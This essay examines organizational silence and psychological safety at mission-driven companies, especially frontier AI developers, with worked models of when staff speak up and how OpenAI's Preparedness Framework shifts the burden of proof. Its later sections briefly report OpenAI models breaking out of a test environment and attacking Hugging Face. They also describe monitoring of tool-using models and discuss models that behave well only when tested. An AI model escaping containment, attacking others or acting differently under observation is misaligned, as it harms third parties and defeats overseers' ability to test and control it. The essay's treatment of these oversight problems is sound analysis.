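# Organizational silence and psychological safety in mission-driven companies, including frontier AI developers

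## Silence, speaking up and psychological safety: the terms and the basic model

Organizational silence occurs when many employees withhold relevant concerns or information. Morrison and Milliken (2000) introduced the term in *Organizational silence* to explain a collective pattern in which most people who see a problem keep it to themselves. Researchers have since used the idea to study many settings, including hospitals, police forces, sports clubs and the Catholic Church, as Knoll (2021) reviews in *Silence in Organizations*. They often study it together with psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without being punished or humiliated.

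### Silence and voice

Knoll's definition of silence, taken from earlier work on abuse in the Canadian military, covers people who hold back what they really think from someone they believe could change things. That includes someone who agrees aloud in a meeting while expecting the plan to fail, and someone who has a question but does not ask it. An employee who is quiet because they have nothing to add is not silent in this sense.

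Voice means raising a concern, objection or suggestion with someone who could act on it. *Speaking Up in Groups*, by Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, adds that voice is discretionary and intended to improve matters, which excludes compulsory incident reports and complaints made out of spite. Morrison's later review of the field, as summarized in *Employee Voice and Silence* on the practitioners' website Psych Safety, uses a narrower definition that covers only informal communication up the hierarchy and excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. The wider definition is more useful for companies whose internal disputes reach regulators and newspapers, as long as one distinguishes internal from external channels. Quitting is a separate response, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit.

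Silence is distinct from the absence of voice, because the same engineer can offer five small suggestions in a week and withhold one serious worry. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found voice and silence largely independent across many studies. A company therefore learns rather little about what its staff withhold by counting the suggestions they make.

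### What psychological safety is not

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School introduced psychological safety to research on work teams in a 1999 paper. The idea has since become popular with managers, and its meaning has blurred. In *The Fearless Organization* (2018), in a passage that Quartz reprinted, she distinguishes it from trust. Trust is about whether a particular person or organization will keep their word in the future. Psychological safety is about what happens in the next few seconds, and it describes a group, whose members tend to perceive it similarly. Her example is a hospital worker who may completely trust a doctor's medical judgment but still doesn't ask about a medication because she fears a scolding.

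Working in a psychologically safe team can also be uncomfortable. Edmondson describes companies where people are polite in the meeting, disagree in the corridor afterwards and then fail to carry out what was decided. A psychologically safe team would have had the argument in the meeting, and it might well have been unpleasant. She also treats safety and performance standards as separate dimensions. A workplace with high safety and low standards is pleasant, but people learn little there. She worries most about high standards combined with low safety, which she calls the "anxiety zone", where people work hard and are afraid to mention problems. A company with an urgent mission and very able staff could easily end up in this position.

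Of the confusions about psychological safety, mistaking it for job security matters most in practice. Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) write in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* that psychological safety does not include job security. According to Psych Safety's piece of the same title, one of their examples is Google, where some employees saw the 2023 layoffs as a breach of psychological safety. Under the definition they were wrong, because a company can cut jobs to save money and still let people speak freely. The distinction is less clear when someone loses their job soon after raising an objection. If colleagues connect the two events, rightly or wrongly, they will change their beliefs about what happens to people who object.

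Edmondson and Kerrissey also distinguish being heard from getting one's way. Leaders can listen to an objection, weigh it and overrule it without harming psychological safety. So a safety researcher who argues for a delay and loses has not shown that the company punishes dissent, though she may have shown that dissent there has little effect. Edmondson and Kerrissey doubt that anyone can create psychological safety by decree. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* reports their view of a bill to require it, which the Rhode Island state senate passed in 2024. They say groups build psychological safety "interaction by interaction", and a rule cannot do that for them.

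### Mission-driven companies and frontier AI developers

A mission-driven company is one whose stated purpose beyond profit shapes whom it hires, what it decides and how staff see their work. Most companies publish a purpose, so the distinction here depends on whether staff joined because of it and whether they would feel they had lost more than a salary if they left.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, fit the description unusually well. OpenAI says it aims for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity, Anthropic says it wants the world to make the transition to very powerful AI safely, and Google DeepMind says it builds AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. These companies employ safety teams, who test models for dangerous abilities, look for behavior the developers did not intend, design safeguards and advise on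 whether a model is ready for release. The staff see problems early because the model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it. They see failed tests, odd results in training runs and launch dates that have been brought forward. Outsiders mostly see what the company publishes, so they cannot ask about a test they don't know exists. If the staff who know about a problem stay silent, there may be nobody else to raise it in time.

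### How a whole organization falls silent

The model starts at the top of the hierarchy. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account for general readers, traces silence to two causes. The first is that managers, like most people, dislike negative feedback. They avoid it, and when they get it anyway, they may ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the person who brought it. Criticism from subordinates stings more than criticism from superiors because it seems less legitimate and threatens the manager's standing.

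The second root is managers' unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested and cannot be trusted, that top management knows best about anything important, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization while dissent is a sign of trouble.

A manager who fears criticism and believes these things will centralize decisions. He will not set up regular surveys or other ways for information to travel upward, because he expects to learn little from them. When staff object to a planned change, he assumes that they feel threatened by it or have not understood it. When he wants an opinion, he asks someone who is likely to share his own.

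Staff then work out together what all this means, a process Morrison and Milliken call collective sensemaking. People compare notes, much of it second-hand, and come to share a view that speaking up is futile, dangerous or both. Morrison and Milliken call this a climate of silence. The shared view can be much bleaker than the facts justify. For example, someone might dissent and soon afterwards miss a promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but people repeat the story, and soon everybody believes that critics do not get promoted. A fall in speaking up among people who only saw or heard of a punishment is usually called a chilling effect, and on this account it can occur even when nobody has been punished.

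Silence then reinforces the managers' beliefs that helped cause it. Managers hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees. Staff who feel shut out grow less committed, which seems to confirm that they never cared much about the organization. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Employees' reports that they are afraid to speak are therefore good evidence of what they believe, but weaker evidence of how often the company punishes anyone for speaking up.

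The sequence as a whole was a theory in 2000, and when Knoll reviewed the field two decades later, he still listed it as something for researchers to test, because most studies had looked at individuals and teams. Morrison and colleagues did examine its final link, from shared belief to behavior, among 253 engineers in 42 work groups at a chemical company in India. Members spoke up more in groups that believed speaking up was safe and effective, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own attitudes. The groups' climate scores ranged from 2.86 to 5.79 on a 7-point scale, although all the groups were in one division under the same top management. Morrison and Milliken had expected a climate of silence to pervade a whole organization, but at this company the climate varied between work groups, which is a reason for caution about saying that a company "has" a culture of silence.

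In their model, Morrison and Milliken also predicted more silence under long-serving top teams, in tall hierarchies, and where managers differ from their staff in background. They expected less in industries that change fast, because firms there need new ideas to survive, which suggests that silence should be less common at AI developers. But they also argued that beliefs about speaking up take hold most firmly among people who resemble one another and depend on one another's work, as people in a research laboratory often do. A laboratory's shared beliefs could therefore be strong, whether they encourage speaking up or discourage it.

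### Three motives for staying silent

From the outside, one silent employee looks much like another. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, sort them by motive:

- Acquiescent silence comes from resignation. The person has given up on making a difference.
- Defensive silence comes from fear of what will happen to the speaker.
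- Prosocial silence comes from a wish to protect other people or the organization.

Knoll and a colleague later added opportunistic silence to the list, in which people keep knowledge to themselves to gain an advantage or avoid extra work. Prosocial silence deserves the most attention in mission-driven companies, because the people most devoted to the organization may be the most inclined to it. Knoll cites a case study of a start-up whose founders could not come to terms with the managers they had brought in. They held back their views to protect relationships they thought the firm needed to survive, but the firm closed.

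Van Dyne and colleagues also predict that observers will misread the motives behind silence more often than the motives behind speech, because silence gives them little evidence. An executive may mistake resignation for agreement, and a critic outside the company may mistake loyalty for fear. Different motives also need different remedies. A promise of no retaliation addresses fear, but it does not help someone who has concluded that nobody will act on what she says.

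### A rule for when to speak

A simple piece of arithmetic brings these ideas together. A person speaks up if

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is the value of changing it, q is the chance of a penalty and C is the size of that penalty. The person measures B and C in the same units, by whatever he or she cares about. C need not mean dismissal. Psych Safety's *Calculus of Voice* lists lost status, exclusion, embarrassment and extra work among the costs that people weigh. Resignation in this scheme is a low p. Fear is a high q, a high C, or both. Prosocial silence enters through C as well, if one counts harm to colleagues or to the organization as part of the cost.

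For example, an engineer might think a product has a fault and wonder whether to say so before launch. She sees a 0.1 chance that speaking up will change the decision, and she values that change at 100. She also sees a 0.3 chance of a penalty, and she rates its harm at 20. The expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 6, so she speaks up.

If her company has a mission she believes in, a faulty launch would also damage a cause she cares about, and B rises to 150. But C rises too, say to 60. Her colleagues are now her friends and fellow believers, and a loyalty norm, the expectation that members put the group's interests and reputation before their own objections, can make criticism look like betrayal. If she loses her place, she also loses the chance to work on what matters most to her. The benefit side is now 15 and the cost side 18, so she stays silent, although she cares more about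 the outcome than before.

| Case | p | B | q | C | p × B | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mission | 0.1 | 100 | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 6 | speaks |
| Mission raises both stakes | 0.1 | 150 | 0.3 | 60 | 15 | 18 | silent |
| Same mission, leaders easier to persuade | 0.15 | 150 | 0.3 | 60 | 22.5 | 18 | speaks |
| Same mission, penalty less likely | 0.1 | 150 | 0.2 | 60 | 15 | 12 | speaks |

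The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other values. With p and q fixed, a mission favors speaking only if it multiplies B by more than it multiplies C. Here it multiplied B by 1.5 and C by 3. The lower rows of the table show that small changes can reverse the result. In the mission case, the engineer speaks again if p rises above 0.12 or q falls below 0.25.

The rule ignores the burden of staying silent. Morrison and Milliken describe the strain of knowing about a problem while acting as if there were none, and a longitudinal study by Knoll and colleagues linked fearful and resigned silence to symptoms of burnout. If staying silent would give the engineer more than 3 units of bad conscience, she speaks after all. The rule also assumes that people calculate. In their typology of fear at work, summarized in Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear*, Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño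 and Edmondson (2009) argue that people in intense fear with no time to think freeze, and that people really weigh the pros and cons only when their fear is mild and they have plenty of time. A quick, habitual silence can look like a considered choice when the person explains it afterwards, which can distort interviews about why people kept silent.

So a mission encourages both speaking up and silence, and evidence has to settle the net effect. The survey of engineers in India gives a first hint. Morrison and colleagues asked the engineers how strongly they identified with their work group, and had the group leaders rate how much each one spoke up. Where the group's climate favored voice, each extra point of identification (on a five-point scale) went with 1.21 more points of voice (on a seven-point scale). Where the climate was unfavorable, it went with only 0.33 more, so attachment was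 still associated with speaking up, but much less strongly. The survey was a snapshot, so it cannot show whether identification or voice came first. It also differs from the case of the engineer with the faulty product. The attachment was to a team of about six people, which may work quite differently from devotion to a cause, and the ratings also covered things like ideas for new projects, which are much safer to raise than objections to a launch.

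## Surveys of silence and psychological safety at work

Researchers have mostly studied silence by asking employees about it, because there is little else to measure. But someone who hides a concern from a boss may also hide it from a researcher.

### What people keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, financial services, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) could recall feeling unable to raise something important with a boss at least once. The interviewees had been in their jobs for four years on average and a single occasion was enough to count, so their answers about everyday comfort are more informative. About half (51%) generally felt comfortable speaking up, 23% said they definitely did not, and 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain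 issues. Most people in this last group could talk about their own tasks and projects but not about wider problems in the organization.

People most often avoided raising the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35%). One consultant did not report a senior colleague she thought incompetent because she did not want to hurt his feelings or seem to be complaining. A man at a not-for-profit organization said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell the project directors about holes in the research process. Staff at an AI laboratory could similarly stay silent about a flawed safety test.

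The most common reason for silence was fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker", and of the damage it would do to relationships. The belief that speaking up would be futile came third, according to an excerpt from Harvard Business Review in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. Milliken and colleagues recruited volunteers for the interviews from four part-time MBA classes, told them what the study was about and entered them in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. People with a story to tell were probably more likely to sign up, so the interviews are better evidence of what silence is like than of how common it is.

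Other surveys give more weight to futility. An article on the website of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology mentions some evidence that the belief that speaking up is pointless, which it calls apathy, may be more common than fear. Lean Blog's *What 21,050 Clinicians Told Us About Fear and Futility* (2026) describes a Penn Nursing study in which more than 40% of clinicians did not trust management to act. The blogger uses the study to promote a book, so his reading deserves some caution. Chinese nurses in *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence in the Relationship Between Change Fatigue* (2026), by contrast, scored highest on prosocial silence, perhaps because they did not want to embarrass colleagues or upset the ward. The most common motive seems to depend on the workplace and on how researchers ask the question.

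### Measuring psychological safety in teams

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety by asking team members to rate the accuracy of seven statements. Examples are that the team often holds mistakes against people, that members can bring up problems and tough issues, and that it is difficult to ask other members for help. A team's score is the average of its members' ratings, with ratings of the negative statements reversed.

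Teams that scored higher on psychological safety did more of what Edmondson calls learning behavior, such as seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors. Learning behavior was associated with better performance and accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. Edmondson also measured team efficacy, a team's confidence that it can do its job. Once she controlled for psychological safety, efficacy had no association with learning behavior. So a very able, confident team may still hide mistakes from one another.

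All seven statements are about the respondent's own team. This suited Edmondson's question, but it makes the scale less useful for studying silence toward senior managers. Members of a safety team could give their team the highest possible score and still be afraid to tell the chief executive that a product is not ready.

Even within a team, the average can be misleading, because a unit can score respectably while its most junior members, who may be the first to see a problem, keep quiet. In a 2006 study of 23 neonatal intensive care units by Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson, doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was narrower in units whose leaders invited and appreciated contributions from everyone, a behavior Nembhard and Edmondson call leader inclusiveness.

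Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples, with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, in a meta-analysis of psychological safety. According to Psych Safety's summary, they confirmed that psychological safety is associated with learning, performance and engagement, and that it is related to leadership and team design. The evidence is much thinner for whole companies. In *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?*, Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers knew little about how psychological safety works at that level, or whether it helps over time.

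People also disagree about whether more psychological safety is always better. In *The limits of psychological safety* (2023), Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli reported that performance on routine tasks improved as psychological safety rose to a moderate level, then declined when it was very high. The decline was weaker where employees felt collectively accountable for results. Psych Safety lists an article on their paper alongside the words "no such thing as too much psychological safety". The disagreement is partly about definitions. If psychological safety means only that nobody gets punished for candor, tolerance of careless work is a problem of low standards, which Edmondson treats as a separate dimension. The accountability result fits her view quite well. In any case, performance on routine tasks doesn't measure whether staff will report a dangerous fault.

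### Why open debate can coexist with silence

The most important result for mission-driven companies is that speaking up (voice) and withholding (silence) are only weakly related. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan pooled 162 papers for *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* and found a correlation of −0.15 between the two, after correcting for measurement error. If they were exact opposites, the correlation would be −1. Differences in how much people speak up account for only about 2% of the differences in how much they withhold (−0.15 squared).

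To explain this, Sherf and colleagues draw on two systems from personality research, one that makes people pursue rewards and another that makes them watch for threats and avoid them. Speaking up belongs mainly to the first system, because the speaker wants to change something. Withholding belongs to the second, because the silent person wants to avoid harm. Voice should therefore depend more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something, and silence should depend more on psychological safety. The table shows how much of the variation explained by their analysis came from each belief.

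| Outcome | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

The percentages are shares of the explained variation only, so the 85% does not mean psychological safety accounts for 85% of all silence. There was also less evidence on silence, with roughly 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

An employee either raises a given issue or stays silent about it, but across many issues one team can show both more voice and more silence than another. Suppose one team notices 40 problems in a month, raises 30 and withholds 10, while another notices 12, raises 10 and withholds 2. The first team has three times as much voice and five times as much silence. A manager who counted only the problems raised would conclude that the first team was more open.

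The rule that people speak when p × B exceeds q × C helps explain why the two beliefs matter differently. Most suggestions carry little risk for the person making them, so q × C is close to zero and the main question is whether anyone will act. An objection to a launch or to a colleague's competence can bring a heavy penalty, so q matters much more. A company's staff could therefore argue fiercely about research methods every day yet never mention the few subjects they think are dangerous to raise. Visitors who noticed the arguments might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that people there say what they think.

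According to the newsletter someselectedstories, James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees in *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, and 42% admitted to withholding information despite appearing communicative. The survey found no statistical differences by gender, education or income. Formal channels for speaking up do not necessarily help. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (2023) includes evidence that silence can become normal where such channels are a front for leaders who do not want to listen. It recommends that hospitals also have channels for suggestions that do not fit the organization's existing goals, especially when goals conflict, as patient safety and finances sometimes do.

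The division between the two beliefs is less clear for warnings. Researchers separate promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points out a problem or risk. According to Psych Safety, Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety is more closely linked to prohibitive voice than to promotive voice. Psych Safety also reports, from Morrison's 2023 review of the field, that people feel more anxious when they point out a problem and prouder when they make a suggestion. Sherf and colleagues still class a warning as an approach behavior, because the person takes a risk to protect the group. Both beliefs probably affect whether a safety researcher reports a bad test result.

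A summary on Research Square advises managers to encourage voice by telling employees what happened to their ideas, including why some were dropped. To reduce silence, it recommends protecting employees from backlash and giving them several ways to raise sensitive subjects, such as anonymous surveys and meetings with their boss's boss. This advice is inferred from the surveys, and trials that try to raise psychological safety are a better test of it.

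Withholding concerns also seems to be hard on the people who do it. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 studies of 34,975 people and found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less voice. Silence accounted for 92% of the explained variation in burnout and voice for 8%. The direction of causation is uncertain, since exhausted people may also have less energy to argue.

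### Hospital surveys in 2026

Silence Kills 2.0 is a survey of more than 3,500 US clinicians and healthcare administrators by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) and Crucial Learning, a training company. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, compared with 10% in the original survey, which Maxfield, Grenny and colleagues published as *Silence Kills* (2005).

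The figures were higher for two specific kinds of conduct. Among respondents who saw colleagues break rules, 47% said they confronted the person and fully expressed their concern, as did 53% of those who saw mistakes. About half therefore did not give their full opinion to the person responsible, despite their profession's obvious duty to patients. These events are common in hospitals, with 40% of respondents seeing someone break a rule at least weekly and 22% seeing a mistake in patient care that often.

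The rise from 10% to 32% is encouraging but hard to interpret. Different people answered each time, and *The Silent Treatment*, an earlier follow-up in the series, used convenience samples of association members, who may not be typical of the profession. After twenty years of campaigns for candor, clinicians may also have learned which answer is expected. Crucial Learning also has a commercial interest in the subject. *4 Crucial Conversations for Adopting AI In Healthcare* uses the survey to promote the company's training.

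AACN also reports that 89% of teams in the top tenth for candor were more proactive in looking for ways to improve care and felt more empowered to propose new practices, compared with 32% of low-scoring teams. But the same respondents described both their candor and their team's initiative, and someone who likes her unit will probably rate it well on both.

### What the questionnaires miss

When one person answers all the questions on a survey, a good mood or a grudge about pay can push the answers in the same direction and create a correlation between largely unrelated things. Researchers call this common-method bias. The usual remedy is to collect some of the data from a second source. Edmondson, for example, had people outside the teams rate their performance, and Morrison and colleagues asked group leaders in India how much each engineer spoke up. This works much less well for silence,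 because leaders cannot rate concerns they have never heard.

A larger sample does not reduce the bias from employees who give safe answers because they suspect their employer can identify them. HRTech Cube's *Nearly 50% of Healthcare Workers Report Low Safety Culture* describes a result that Press Ganey, a company that runs surveys for hospitals, drew from 2025 data from 1.3 million healthcare employees. With so many respondents, chance has little effect on the result, but fear of being identified could still bias it as much as it would in a survey of a hundred people.

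Reverse causation is another difficulty. Psychological safety may make people speak up, or people may speak up, find that nothing bad happens and then feel safe. Sherf and colleagues tested this by surveying the same employees repeatedly over six months. Perceived impact predicted later voice and psychological safety predicted later silence, but neither behavior predicted later beliefs. This is much better evidence than a single survey. It still relies on what employees say about themselves, and a change that affects both beliefs and behavior, such as a new manager, could produce some of the pattern. Six months may also be too short to catch rare events, such as a colleague's dismissal after an objection.

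Workplace surveys are also subject to survivorship bias because they usually miss people who have left. Silence Kills 2.0 found that people who fully spoke up were significantly less likely to be considering leaving within six months. If the silent people do leave, the next survey will show a more candid workforce even if the hospital has not changed. If the most outspoken people resign instead, a survey of those who remain will show less candor than the company once had.

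*Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, a study by Edmondson and two colleagues, followed employees over time. According to Psych Safety, it found that new hires start with more psychological safety than their longer-serving colleagues and lose it as they stay. A company that hires quickly, as frontier AI developers have, will have many employees at the start of this decline.

Together the two effects can be large. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees feel safe. Over a year, 20 of the other 30 leave, and the company replaces them with newcomers who all feel safe. The next survey shows a rise from 70% to 90%, although no one who stayed has changed their mind and managers treat dissent as they did before. To detect this, researchers would need to report results by length of service and question the people who left, though those people may have their own reasons for remembering the company badly.

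## Unspoken rules about speaking up, and the proof demanded of speculative concerns

An employee may keep quiet in front of a manager who has never punished anybody because she already believes that managers resent criticism. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied such taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or improper. People seem to bring these beliefs from elsewhere, and Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes them as internalized from dealing with authority over time. These beliefs would help explain why managers ask for opinions and get silence, an experience described in Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship*.

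Detert and Edmondson first interviewed employees at a large high-technology company and found them reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. This reluctance stemmed from quite specific beliefs about what bosses dislike. They then used a survey to test whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In further work that included vignettes (short invented situations that respondents react to), they developed questionnaire scales for five of the beliefs. The scales helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for personality and leadership. So two people with similar temperaments and equally approachable bosses may still withhold different amounts because they hold different beliefs about bosses in general.

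The prediction may be partly circular, because agreeing that people should not raise half-formed ideas is close to reporting that one doesn't raise them. It is also unclear how far these beliefs vary by individual. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* offers a model in which teams and whole organizations come to share them. If the model is right, people who join a laboratory without these beliefs could acquire them there.

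Under the earlier rule, a person speaks when the expected benefit, p × B, exceeds the expected harm, q × C. An employee with an implicit voice theory assumes a value for q, the chance of a penalty, without checking it. Suppose p is 0.1, B is 100 and C is 50. Her boss would penalize an objection one time in 20, so the expected harm is 2.5 against an expected benefit of 10, and she should speak. But she assumes q is 0.3, which raises the expected harm to 15, so she stays silent and never learns that her estimate was too high.

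### The five beliefs

*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five beliefs in a short summary of the research. The examples here are invented.

- The boss will take it as personal criticism. A researcher finds a weakness in a testing procedure and assumes that her manager designed it, or is at least attached to it.
- One needs solid data or a solution first. She has a suspicion but no experiment to support it, so she waits.
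- Do not bypass the boss. She could write to the head of safety, but going over her manager's head would look disloyal.
- Do not embarrass the boss in public. The weekly meeting is the obvious place to mention the problem, but her manager would hear about it in front of his colleagues.
- Speaking up harms careers. She expects that whoever decides on promotions will remember her as difficult.

Several of these are reasonable as manners, since most managers would rather hear about a problem in private first. But they cause trouble when someone holds all of them at once. If she cannot go over her manager's head or speak in the meeting, she can only talk to him alone, and she expects him to take that personally. A request for more data, even one she makes only of herself, can then postpone the conversation indefinitely.

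### What it costs to wait for proof

The belief about data and solutions matters most for AI developers because people with concerns about future systems rarely have either. An engineer can show colleagues a cracked part, but a researcher who suspects that the next model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards has no comparable evidence, since the model is unfinished and the right test may not exist. Even a good test result will not rule out the problem if the model can recognize when someone is testing it. The researcher probably has no solution to offer either, and may be speaking up to ask for the time and computing power to find one.

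Suppose that delaying a launch costs 1 unit, that the harm she fears would cost 50, and that a delay would prevent it. Delay is worthwhile when its cost is smaller than the expected harm:

1 < probability × 50

The probability of harm therefore has to exceed 1/50, or 2%, to justify acting. A manager who acts only when harm is "more likely than not" will discard every concern with a probability between 2% and 50%.

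| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Better choice | Choice under "more likely than not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | launch | launch |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1 | delay | launch |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | delay | launch |
| 40% | 20 | 1 | delay | launch |
| 60% | 30 | 1 | delay | delay |

At 40%, the manager accepts an expected loss of 20 to save 1.

The lack of a solution does affect the calculation, because a delay may achieve nothing if nobody knows how to fix the problem. If a delay has only a one in four chance of preventing the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 8%. This gives the demand for a solution some justification, but not much, since 50% would be the right threshold only if a delay had just a 4% chance of working.

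Waiting for proof does more damage when several people each hold a piece of the evidence. Suppose a danger has an initial probability of 2%, and three people on different teams each notice something odd. Each observation is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the observations are otherwise independent. Someone who knows only her own observation should put the probability at about 8%, while someone who knows all three should put it at about 57%. If each person waits until she is more than 50% sure, none of them speaks, even though their combined evidence meets that standard.

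People who raise low-probability concerns will usually turn out to be wrong. If someone raises ten separate concerns, each with a 10% chance of being right, there is a 35% chance that all ten prove groundless. Yet in the example, each was worth a delay, because the expected harm was 5 and the harm from delaying was 1. Colleagues who judge her by how often she was right will stop listening, and she may well stop speaking. A fairer test would be whether things she called 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time, but few people state their worries as probabilities, and the test requires many such estimates.

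### Why organizations ask for evidence

Managers have good reasons to want evidence, and the simplest is that their time is limited. If staff raise 200 concerns in a year and the company delays for each one, it loses 200 units, as much as it would lose from four of the disasters in the example. If fewer than four of the concerns are real, the company would have done better to ignore them all. People also learn to disregard alarms after many false ones.

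The harm estimate of 50 is also easy to inflate. If an employee puts it at 5,000, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.02%, and almost any worry will pass. A company that acted on expected harm without asking for evidence would give the most influence to whoever described the worst catastrophe. It could also end up listening to the people its leaders like. Requiring everyone to show evidence gives a junior employee with a good experiment a better chance against a well-connected colleague.

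Hindsight makes low standards of proof for concerns look better than they are. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well supported. But reporters look for ignored warnings after a disaster and have no reason to look for those that were not followed by harm. The executives also gave the schedule as their reason, so the episode doesn't show that they would have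 acted on better evidence.

Most of these objections are about what it takes to stop a launch, and they apply much less to letting people mention a worry. If an afternoon's check costs 0.01 units and would reliably show whether the concern is right, it is worth doing even when the chance that the concern is right is only about 0.02%. A company can therefore ask for very little evidence before it listens, more before it investigates at length, and much more before it halts a project. An employee who believes she needs solid data before she says anything is applying the standard for halting a project.

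### Rules that move the burden of proof

An organization can also set a default for uncertain cases. It can go ahead unless someone shows that a system is dangerous, or hold back until someone shows that it is safe enough. The best-known example is NASA, whose managers slid from the second default to the first. Fortune (2025) reported a similar charge against OpenAI by Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research. He argued that a company post about safety tipped OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

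OpenAI has since adopted several rules that take the opposite approach. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

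On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent. It reached a firm finding 25 days later, when, after more evaluations, it believed that the model was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If OpenAI had waited for that finding, some of the controls might have come almost a month later.

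The company had acted on a presumption before. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 it was already treating new models as though they could pose High risk. But the August decision is weak evidence of what a precautionary rule achieves by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency of its new safeguards: the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. A company that has just had a serious accident might have become more careful without any rule.

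Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a "cannot rule out" rule needs a trigger. In this case, the trigger was strong performance on existing cybersecurity evaluations. A researcher worried about a danger that nobody has learned to measure cannot trigger the rule this way, and still has to persuade someone to build the test.

OpenAI applied the same principle to individual alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors models while they use tools and reports likely breaches of important security limits to the responsible teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an engineer on duty does not have to prove that something is wrong. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers,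 and the wider security work caused significant delays to research. OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety research into the new secure environments, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed safety work too.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI companies, saying they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases* that these documents can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

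This puts the burden of proof on the side that can more easily meet it. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than 2% of the time in a given kind of run, a tester needs 149 independent runs without a failure, which a company can arrange much more easily than one worried employee can. The calculation only works if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere, which is one reason a safety case for AI has to include more than test results.

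On September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues compare the safety cases produced by AI alignment researchers with established safety practice and also find limits. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

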